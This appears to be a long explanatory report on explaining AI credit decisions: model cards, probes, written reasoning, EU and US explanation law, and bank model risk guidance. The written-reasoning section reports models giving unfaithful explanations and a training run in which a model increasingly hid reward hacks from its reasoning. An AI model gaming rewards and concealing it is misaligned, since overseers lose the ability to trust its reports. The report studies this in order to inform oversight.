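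At its best, a model card is good evidence of how a named version of a model performed on certain tests and what uses its maker intended. A lender can use it to rule out a scoring model that performs badly for older applicants, if the maker tested for that. But it doesn't show why the model refused Alice, or how the model will treat a kind of application that nobody tested.

### One score, different models

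A correct test result can still leave out differences between models that matter to an operator. Suppose a lender is choosing between two models that read income figures from payslips, and both model cards list an accuracy of 97%. Model E misreads the same three payslips out of every hundred on every attempt, while Model F has a 3% chance of misreading any payslip on each attempt. If the lender runs each payslip through four times, Model E reads 97% of them correctly all four times, but Model F does so for only about 89% (0.97⁴).

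The two models need different safeguards. With Model F, the lender can run each payslip several times and take the most common answer. That would not help with Model E, whose mistakes repeat, so the lender has to find out what the three payslips have in common and send similar ones to staff. The lender can't tell from the 97% figure which safeguard to use.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 18 current models. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and all four variants in a family.

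The consistency scores of those five models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, a difference in reliability of about 12 points. Their single-try results differed by only two points from best to worst, so a buyer who looked only at those might reasonably choose on price.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong in four attempts. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and these figures don't mean that leading models fail 14% of easy tasks. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which makes the figures less of a concern for a lender that gives its model only typed text. Both points support reporting more than one number. A model card could easily give the single-try score, the consistency score and a breakdown by type of input, so that the operator could check the results closest to its own use.

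### Cards and scores for a different version

A model card's results apply to the version that the maker tested. The 2018 proposal for model cards already included the version and release date, but Abraham and Bucknall found that customers of the large AI companies generally can't confirm that the tested version is the one answering their requests.

In a well-known case from April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high ranking on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer. The ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, so a developer who downloaded Maverick because of the ranking got a different model. Meta had labelled the score as experimental, but LMArena said afterwards that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

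In other cases, the model is in use before any full account of it exists. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes how Google published its report on the model's capabilities and risks weeks after releasing the model. An AI governance expert called the report "meager." During those weeks, operators had no current documentation to check before using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

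It also isn't always clear what a score describes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the index it uses to compare leading models scored two of them, Fable 5 and Sol, as deployed systems with fallbacks, so their scores reflect more than the main model. That is arguably the right measure for someone buying the whole service, but a developer who uses the main model without the same fallbacks could get different results.

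Wan and colleagues have separate indicators for a versioning protocol, a change log and quantization, which means storing a model's internal numbers at lower precision to cut running costs. Quantization can slightly change a model's answers, and a maker could serve a quantized copy under the same name with a card that describes the full-precision original. If the card and every logged answer carried a version identifier, the operator could at least check that they match. But a maker's card will never include the operator's settings, such as the lender's 25% approval limit, so the operator has to document those itself.

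### How a probe works

Unlike a model card, in which the maker describes the model from outside, a probe starts from what happens inside it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A lender that uses such a model to assess written loan applications might want to know whether its activations encode the applicant's sex.

The lender first collects several thousand applications and labels each one "woman" or "man". It runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer, without changing the model. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations:

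p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men. A probe with only two activations might have weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. For an application with activations of 2 and 1, the sum is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82, which the lender would read as "probably a woman".

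Finally, the lender tests the probe on applications it held back. It may repeat the procedure for every layer and keep the probe that works best. The probe is called linear because it only adds up weighted activations. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced the method on image classifiers. Azaria and Mitchell applied it in 2023 to test whether a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones.

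### Information that the model doesn't use

Even if the probe identifies the applicant's sex with 100% accuracy, that doesn't show that the lender's model discriminates. A tiny model might have two activations, h₁, which reflects income, and h₂, which is 1 for women and 0 for men. In one version the approval score is 2h₁, and in another it is 2h₁ − 0.5h₂. The activations are identical in both versions, so the same probe works perfectly on both, but only the second lowers women's scores. The same probe reading can come from models that behave differently, as can the same list of SHAP values.

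A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so the lender can't take a poor result as proof that the model contains no information about sex.

A probe may also have learned the task itself, without much help from the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict these labels from the model's activations. The model can't have learned labels that the researchers made up afterwards, so any success must come from the probe memorising which word has which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A score of 97% on the real task is weak evidence that the information is easy to find in the model if the probe also scores 93% on random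 labels, and much better evidence if it scores only 60% on them.

A control task still can't show whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. In the tiny model, switching h₂ from 1 to 0 leaves the first version's score unchanged and raises the second's by 0.5, so this intervention distinguishes two versions that the probe could not.

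*Legible Failures* (2026) describes a causal test of this kind on eight language models. Each model had to track which item belonged to which entity in a passage full of distractions, with six possible answers. The researchers trained a probe to read the answer from the activations. Whenever the probe's reading differed from the model's output, they pushed the activations towards the probe's reading, without using the correct answer. Accuracy went up in all eight models.

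This result supports both halves of the distinction. In the cases the procedure repaired, the activations contained the right answer, but the model didn't use it and gave a wrong one. The repair showed that this part of the activations can affect the output. It didn't show that the model relies on it in ordinary use, because the researchers created a state the model had not reached by itself.

### Probes on new kinds of input

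A lender that trained its probe on typed applications will eventually receive one dictated over the phone or written half in Spanish. Early probes for truth did badly on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that they could fail on something as basic as a negated sentence, and Marks and Tegmark suggested that the probes had found other features that were merely correlated with truth in the training data.

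More recent tests show the same weakness in other tasks. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes that judged learners' language proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on essays from new collections. The researchers think the probes had partly learned to recognise the language and the topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's Gemini models struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations, both common in real use.

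*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) gives a different explanation for the failures of probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes also got worse on new kinds of task, especially when the answers were long. But a new probe trained on the new task worked well, so the model still represented the information, only differently. In that case, the operator needs to retrain the probe for each type of input. If the original probe had only recognised the topic, the operator would need better training examples rather than more of the same kind.

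Some probes keep working after the model or the test conditions change. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four open models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The probes still worked, so an auditor may not need to train new ones for every release. In *Legible Failures*, a probe trained once and then frozen kept its advantage over the model's own confidence with unfamiliar vocabulary, new distracting text and a different amount of interference.

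Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier that used only the text of the request. The probes were clearly better on one set of test prompts, but on a second set their advantage almost disappeared for some models. On that second set they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so they were partly detecting alarming language. Anyone who relies on a probe should make the same comparison, because a text classifier is easier to run and understand, and if it does as well, there is little reason to look inside the model.

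Researchers sometimes go further and try to describe the whole procedure by which a network reaches its output, which they call a mechanistic explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched small networks exhaustively for explanations that met the field's usual standards, and found many different ones for the same network. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 could be computing "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both descriptions give the same output for every possible input, so no test of the network's outputs can favour either. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to predict the output, but it becomes a problem if an engineer edits the network on the assumption that one description is the true one. The networks in the study were tiny,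 though, and it is not clear how often equally good explanations of a large model would lead to different predictions.

A probe result is good evidence that specific information can be read from a specific place in the model, for inputs like those in the test. To support a stronger claim, such as that the model ignores an applicant's sex, an operator has to intervene on the model or change the application and run the model again.

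### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they give an answer. For a loan officer, this is the most convenient explanation because it is in plain English and appears to show how the model reached its decision. But the written reasoning could omit something that influenced the answer, or include a step that made no difference to it.

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the first of these in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed models worked examples in which the correct answer was always A, then asked them new multiple-choice questions. The models chose A more often, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. The models are old now, but the design is still useful because the researchers knew what had influenced the answer and could check whether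 the explanation included it.

A more recent example comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a training run in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and put direct pressure on it. Reward hacking means earning a good grade without properly doing the task. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

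Over the same run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

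The percentages come from a small run that wasn't part of any model Google released, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. They do show that the value of written reasoning depends on how the maker trained the model, which an operator usually can't see. Roughly one shortcut in nine went unmentioned even before the pressure took effect, so leaving the reasoning alone during training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

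Anthropic is similarly cautious about written reasoning when it investigates misbehaviour by models. Its researchers read the reasoning, but they also look at which alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changes in similar runs or when they remove part of the situation. A lender could do something similar. If the model's reasoning for a refusal cites an unstable income and never mentions the applicant's neighbourhood, the lender can change only the address and run the application again. It should run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If refusals become less common with the new address, the neighbourhood mattered, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

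Written reasoning is still worth keeping. If a model writes that it misread a monthly salary as an annual one, the lender can check the figure against the payslip and correct the mistake within minutes, even if the rest of the text is unreliable. When the reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is much weaker evidence that the factor had no effect. Applicants may not see the reasoning at all, since Wan and colleagues had to ask each company whether users can view it.

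## Must the reasons given to a person match the model that decided?

European data protection law and US credit law both require an organisation to give true reasons for a decision, but both allow those reasons to leave out most of the model. European law requires more explanation of how the model reached its result, while US law mainly requires the organisation to list the right factors. Under either system, the person usually can't check the reasons without help from a regulator or a court.

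### A good credit score and a refusal

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a customer, whom the courts call CK, because an automated credit assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK invoked Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. This article gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK that information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what she already had.

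In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The court found that she couldn't understand from this how the score came about. In the earlier two-feature example, a lender could describe both Model A and Model B as weighting debt and credit history equally, although their applicants need opposite advice.

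The ruling became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, turned down CK's application because it considered that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough. The company had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the information she had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

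If that is right, Dun & Bradstreet explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal. A better explanation method would not have helped CK, because it would still have explained the wrong score.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company still had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
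- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

For example, if everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same points, CK would see from the intervals that being 26 instead of 33 made no difference. With all four items, she could recalculate her own score.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. Her own calculation could show only that the formula gave the right answer for her. Other people's scores, and the data behind them, would let her test whether the company really used that formula.

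### The procedure "actually applied"

The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice in 2022. The Court answered on 27 February 2025, after deciding a related case about the German scoring company SCHUFA. It held that a person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data to obtain the result. It called this a genuine right to an explanation, covering both how the automated process works and what result it produced for that person.

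The word "actually" means that the organisation must explain the process it used on this person. An account of its usual process, or of a simpler score it keeps for customer enquiries, is not enough. The Court added that the organisation must explain the process even when it is complicated.

However, the Court didn't adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The ruling doesn't forbid a company from giving CK its formula, but the company would still owe her an explanation. In effect, the Court requires a surrogate explanation that is true of the deployed model.

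It is less clear how much detail the explanation needs. Under the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the organisation used. The Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it is unofficial and does not bind the Court. The difference probably matters little, because a bare list of inputs would not explain any procedure or principles.

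The judgment also suggests that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so it left that question to the Vienna court.

The Court then turned to the two conflicting results. If Dun & Bradstreet never showed CK the profile it prepared for the phone company, she can demand it, because a score that a company generates about someone is also that person's data. If the real profiling produced a different result from the "equal weighting" score, the company must explain the difference and how it obtained the real result. The Court left it to the Vienna court to establish whether the results differed.

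By the same reasoning, a lender that decides with a neural network but writes its rejection letters from a simple scorecard would have to explain what the neural network did. If the scorecard would have approved the applicant, the lender would also have to explain why the two disagreed. It couldn't defend itself by showing that the letter described the scorecard accurately.

### Checking an explanation that contains trade secrets

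The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check whether the explanation is accurate. It warned that otherwise any company could supply false information and the right would be useless.

The Court of Justice gave no direct answer. It pointed out that a different part of Article 15 lets people check that their personal data are correct, which would help someone whose file contains an old address. But CK's data could be correct while the company's account of how it used them was false.

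Under the judgment, public bodies do the checking, at least where a company claims secrecy. A company that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. The person should still be told something. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

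This arrangement makes sense because many models can fit one explanation. The formula and other people's scores are the best evidence of whether an explanation is true, and a judge can examine both without passing them to the applicant. But the judge would probably need an expert, as the Vienna court did, and few people would go through such a slow process over a €10 phone contract. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's answer, and the case then still had to return to Vienna.

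### Would a SHAP list or a counterfactual be enough?

The judgment doesn't mention SHAP or any other explanation method, so the answer has to come from the Court's reasoning. The main purpose of the right is to let a person give their view of an automated decision and contest it. The Court noted that people can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

A list of SHAP values alone would probably fail that test. It doesn't reliably show which data the organisation used, since a feature with a SHAP value of zero can still matter. It also doesn't describe a procedure, so the applicant can't tell what would have changed the decision.

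The list would be much more useful if the lender also named all the inputs, described the comparison group and stated the approval limit. Saying what type of model it used would help too, although much more with a weighted sum than with a neural network.

Counterfactuals, which tell a person how different data would have changed the result, are closer to what the Court suggested. A Swiss commentary on the judgment, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, calls this a good method and cites the 2018 article by Wachter and colleagues that proposed it. If the lender tests the changed data on the deployed model, with the same settings and business rules as for a real application, the resulting statement is true of the model that decided.

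Counterfactuals can also distinguish models that SHAP does not. An applicant refused by Model B would learn that paying off the debt alone would have been enough, while an applicant refused by Model A would learn that it would not have been.

A single counterfactual is still a weak explanation, because it covers only one change and the lender chooses which one to disclose. The Court referred to the "extent" to which a variation would have changed the result, which seems to call for more than one convenient example. A lender would be safer giving a list of the data it used, a plain description of how the model combines them, and several variations, including some that would not have helped.

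### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to ask the operator for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

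Article 86 of the EU AI Act helps people whose case falls outside the GDPR right because a human took part. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the provision also covers decisions a person makes on the basis of AI output. If a loan officer reads a model's score and then refuses the loan, the applicant may be able to use Article 86. However, Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right.

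CDBF suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could help courts decide what Article 86 of the AI Act requires. But a court might accept a less detailed explanation under the AI Act than under the GDPR, because the two texts differ and an operator could describe the "main elements" of a decision without saying much about the procedure inside the model.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on its face the right has still applied since August 2026, well before those sections take effect for the listed systems.

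But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the Article 86 right to an explanation can't apply before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already names credit scoring. The applicant's reading fits the decision not to postpone Article 86, but until a court rules on this, anyone refused credit by a fully automated decision should rely on the GDPR first.

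### What a US lender must put in the notice

US law starts with the narrower question of whether the lender has named the principal reasons for its decision. The rule, set out in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell a consumer about a refusal. It must either give specific reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

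The rule covers all credit refusals, whether a model or a loan officer made them. In this respect it is broader than the GDPR right, though it applies only to credit.

The CFPB's official commentary adds that, for scoring systems, the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored. The lender also can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice has to say so.

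The commentary also covers decisions made partly outside the model. If an applicant passes the scoring model but the lender refuses them under a separate rule excluding anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the lender must give bankruptcy as the reason. A SHAP list for the score could be accurate and still be the wrong explanation, since the score did not cause the refusal. If an applicant's score falls in a grey area and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

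A lender also can't give the explanation of someone else's model in place of its own reasons. Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used in a refusal, with up to four key factors that lowered it (or five if credit inquiries are among them). Listing those factors does not satisfy Regulation B, because the applicant needs the reasons for the lender's decision, which may also depend on income, savings and the size of the loan.

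### Two permitted ways to choose the reasons

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons. Under its commentary, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants.

The choice can change the notice. In the invented scorecard below, more points are better and the pass mark is 88.

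| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment record | 30 | 45 | 15 | 39 | 9 |
| Use of existing credit | 20 | 22 | 2 | 35 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 23 | 8 | 19 | 4 |
| Total | 65 | 90 | 25 | 93 | 28 |

If a lender gives two reasons and compares the applicant with those who narrowly passed, the notice lists payment record and length of credit history. If the lender compares the applicant with all applicants, the notice lists use of existing credit and payment record. Both notices comply with the commentary, but an applicant who reads the first has no reason to check the credit-use figure.

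For a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are SHAP values with the sign reversed. One set uses people who just passed as the background data, and the other uses all applicants. So US law already accepts some differences between explanations of the same decision, as long as they come from a sensible choice of comparison group.

The commentary is harder to apply to a model whose features interact. A neural network may produce one score from hundreds of inputs without giving the applicant separate points for each, so the lender has no points to compare with an average. The commentary also allows any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of the two comparisons. A lender that uses SHAP can argue that SHAP extends the comparisons to complex models. But if the comparisons can't be made for that lender's model, nobody can show that the results are similar.

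### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB's position on such models has changed several times. In 2020 one of its officials wrote in a post that the existing rules were flexible enough to be compatible with AI. According to Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), the bureau later added a disclaimer that the post described the notice requirements incompletely.

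The bureau was much stricter in Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It stated that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender therefore can't use its failure to understand its own model as a defence.

An endnote said that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate the model and that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". It added that this may not be possible with less interpretable models. Together, the endnote and the main text implied that a lender that couldn't show the reasons in its notices were correct should stop using the model.

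Requiring the reasons to match the model is a demanding standard, but a lender can sometimes meet it. A lender with a tree-based model can calculate exact SHAP values for a chosen background dataset, and any lender can test the effect of changing an input. Before validating the reasons, though, the lender has to decide whether a principal reason means the factor with the largest shortfall or the one whose correction would help most, since these can be different factors.

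The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its Federal Register (2025) notice gives three general grounds. The bureau wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on businesses, it had less need for guidance because it was cutting back its enforcement, and it did not think anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. The notice doesn't identify any error in the circular on complex algorithms, and describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

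The withdrawal did not change what lenders have to tell applicants. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and the official commentary on accurate reasons remains in place. The circular only explained how the bureau read those rules. A court can still reach the same conclusion about validation, because a lender can hardly know whether its notice is accurate if it doesn't know whether the approximation behind it is right.

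The bureau announced that it would not enforce or rely on the withdrawn guidance while reviewing it, and that it would limit its own enforcement to what the law requires. Other federal regulators and the states keep their powers. Applicants can also sue under the Act, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes.

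The amendments to Regulation B that the bureau published in April 2026 did not change the rules on adverse action notices (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, 2026). The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to strike them down.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's changes to Regulation B may make accurate notices more important. The bureau removed liability for neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, unless the lender intentionally uses a neutral factor as a proxy for that group. To prove intent, a borrower first has to discover that the lender used the factor. If a model marks applicants down because of the college they attended and the notice cites their income, the borrower may never think to ask about the college.

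### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts brought a case with very similar facts. On 10 July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circular, the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged violations of Regulation B and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and brought those claims under its own consumer protection law. Earnest denied the allegations, the settlement is not an admission, and no court has ruled on them.

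The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that when Earnest's employees declined an application manually, they chose one to three reasons for the notice from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu lacked educational factors that the company's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school and the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee allegedly picked another one.

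Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had declined the application. According to the state, the employee had no insight into the scoring model's decision. A reason chosen this way is only a guess about the model, even if it sounds plausible to the applicant.

Even if Earnest had calculated the importance of every factor exactly, an employee could not have selected "school rank" as a reason if the menu did not include it. Regulation B already covers this mistake. The CFPB's circular quoted an official comment that a lender can't simply tick the closest reason on a sample form when the real one is missing.

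Under the settlement, Earnest must adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, and it must be able to validate each reason on every notice. These requirements are close to what the CFPB's endnote called for, but stricter in one respect, because an average accuracy figure for the explanation program would not be enough. The settlement binds only Earnest and does not define an interpretable model, but other lenders can treat it as a sign of what one state regulator expects.

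The $2.5 million also covered allegations of discrimination, so it doesn't show the penalty for inaccurate notices alone. The money went to the state, and the attorney general may decide whether to pass any of it on to consumers. The settlement does not prevent borrowers from bringing their own claims.

### How the two systems compare

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | US Regulation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
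| Decisions covered | Significant decisions by purely automated means, in any field | Credit refusals and similar actions, by a model or a person |
| What must match | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The principal factors actually considered or scored |
| Need to explain how a factor counted | Yes, in plain terms | No |
| Who can check the reasons | A data protection authority or court, which can see trade secrets | Regulators, state attorneys general and courts |
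| What the person can do | Contest the decision, ask for human review, correct data, complain or sue | Correct errors, apply again, complain or sue |

The European standard is harder to satisfy with a simple list of reasons. A lender could comply with Regulation B by naming "length of residence" as a principal reason, but an EU applicant could reasonably ask whether the lender wanted a longer or shorter residence and how much difference it would have made.

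But the US rule has practical advantages. The applicant gets the reasons, or an offer of them, without having to know about a right of access, and the 30-day limit means they arrive while the applicant may still want the loan. Even a short list can reveal an error. Someone who has never missed a payment and reads "delinquent credit obligations" knows that something is wrong.

A US applicant is worse off than CK when the listed reasons look plausible. CK could compare the refusal with a very good score, but a Massachusetts borrower whose notice gave the wrong reason from Earnest's menu had no obvious way to discover the error. The state learned about the menu through an investigation that included the company's internal communications.

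Under both the GDPR and Regulation B, an inaccurate explanation doesn't entitle the person to the loan, and a successful complaint about the reasons may only produce a better explanation of the same refusal. The GDPR gives people a right to contest many automated decisions and have a human review them, but the reviewer can still refuse the loan. The notice rule in Regulation B doesn't include a right to human review.

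### When the SHAP ranking changes between runs

Alice, the refused applicant whose top three reasons were completely different in two SHAP runs, shows how each rule would work in practice.

Suppose a US lender sends her the top three reasons from the first run. All three are factors that the model actually scored. But the lender can't leave out a principal reason, and the second run suggests that it left out three. If a regulator asked the lender to validate the notice, the lender could rerun its own program and get different reasons within seconds.

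Fixing the program's random seed would make the notice repeatable but no more accurate, because the lender would send the same noisy estimate every time. A better approach is to choose a comparison group that the commentary supports, such as all applicants, and increase the sample until the leading reasons stop changing. If five or six factors are still almost equal, the lender can name them all, because the CFPB discourages giving more than four reasons but does not forbid it.

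An average over many retrained models would also be stable, but it does not describe the model the lender used to refuse Alice. A US notice based on that average could misstate the lender's reasons for refusing her, and in the EU the average would not explain the procedure the lender actually applied.

An EU lender could avoid most of the ranking problem by telling Alice how changes to her application would have affected the result. A conventional credit model gives the same score each time it receives the same application, whichever background cases the SHAP program draws. Alice's predicted risk was 0.94, so changing one factor might not have been enough to change the result. The lender may have to describe a combination of changes, such as a smaller loan over a shorter period, and tell her which single changes would have made no difference.

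Suppose the lender sent Alice one SHAP list with the refusal and a different one when she asked for more information. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling would not directly settle this, because the Court required an explanation of the difference between two results, and here the result is the same both times. But Alice could fairly ask which list describes what the lender did, and a lender that had run SHAP only once for each list would have trouble answering.

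Her request might also arrive months later, after the lender has retrained the model. Running her application through the new model would explain how the lender would treat her today, not the decision she asked about. To explain that decision, the lender needs the old model, its settings and her original data. Earnest's settlement requires records of this kind, including each model's parameters and the dates it was in use, and Earnest must keep its documentation of each automated decision for four years. If the lender has overwritten the old model, it can no longer check the reasons it gave Alice, even with a good explanation program.

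## What do bank supervisors expect when a model cannot be fully explained?

Bank supervisors focus on whether a bank understands a model well enough to base lending decisions on it, whereas the rules on refusal notices and access requests are for people who want reasons. Supervisors accept that no model is perfect, but they expect the bank to find out how the model can fail, keep checking it, and make someone responsible for fixing it. Banks call this work model risk management.

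For fifteen years the main US text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Neither document contains a test for how well a bank must be able to explain a model.

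### How a bank checks a model

The work begins with a statement of what the model is for. Suppose a lender wants a score that estimates the chance that a personal loan applicant will default within two years. Later using that score to set credit card limits would be a new use, which the earlier checks may not cover.

The developers then choose the data, the variables and the method, and test the model. Under SR 11-7, they should check that the data represent the bank's customers and try extreme inputs to find where the model stops working.

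The next step is validation, generally by people who did not build the model and have no stake in whether it passes. Validation consists of a review of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Conceptual soundness, the part of validation that examines a model's design, is weakened most when nobody can explain the model. If the model is a weighted sum, a validator can read the weights and ask why, for example, a longer credit history raises the risk score. Nobody can read the weights of a neural network with hundreds of inputs in this way.

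Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened, and it works equally well when nobody understands the model. If a model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default, the bank should expect about 100 defaults. If the defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 10, so chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 20. If 150 borrowers default, the model underestimates the risk for this group, regardless of its SHAP values.

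But the bank only sees repayments from people it lent to, so it will never learn whether Alice, the refused applicant from the earlier sections, would have repaid. A model that wrongly refuses many people like her can still have an excellent record on the loans it approved.

Ongoing monitoring covers changes after launch, such as new kinds of customer or a recession. SR 11-7 adds that only approved staff should be able to edit the code and that the bank should log every change. It also recommends studying overrides, where staff reverse the model's result. If loan officers often overrule the model and turn out to be right, the model probably needs rebuilding.

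All of this depends on "effective challenge", the agencies' term for critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. If a validator discovers that Model B refuses people with little debt and a long credit history, the finding has no effect if the sales department can ignore it. SR 11-7 therefore gives control staff the authority to restrict a model's use, and gives each model an owner who is ultimately accountable for its use and performance.

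Under SR 11-7, a bank should keep an inventory of its models and document each one. The inventory should include recently retired models, any restrictions on use, and the names of the people responsible. The documentation should let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates. These records would help a bank answer questions about an old decision, though SR 11-7 does not specifically require the bank to keep the old model in working order.

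### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 keeps the same basic process but is shorter and much less prescriptive.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main audience | All banks the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mostly banking organisations with over $30 billion in assets |
| Meaning of model risk | Adverse consequences, including poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
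| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
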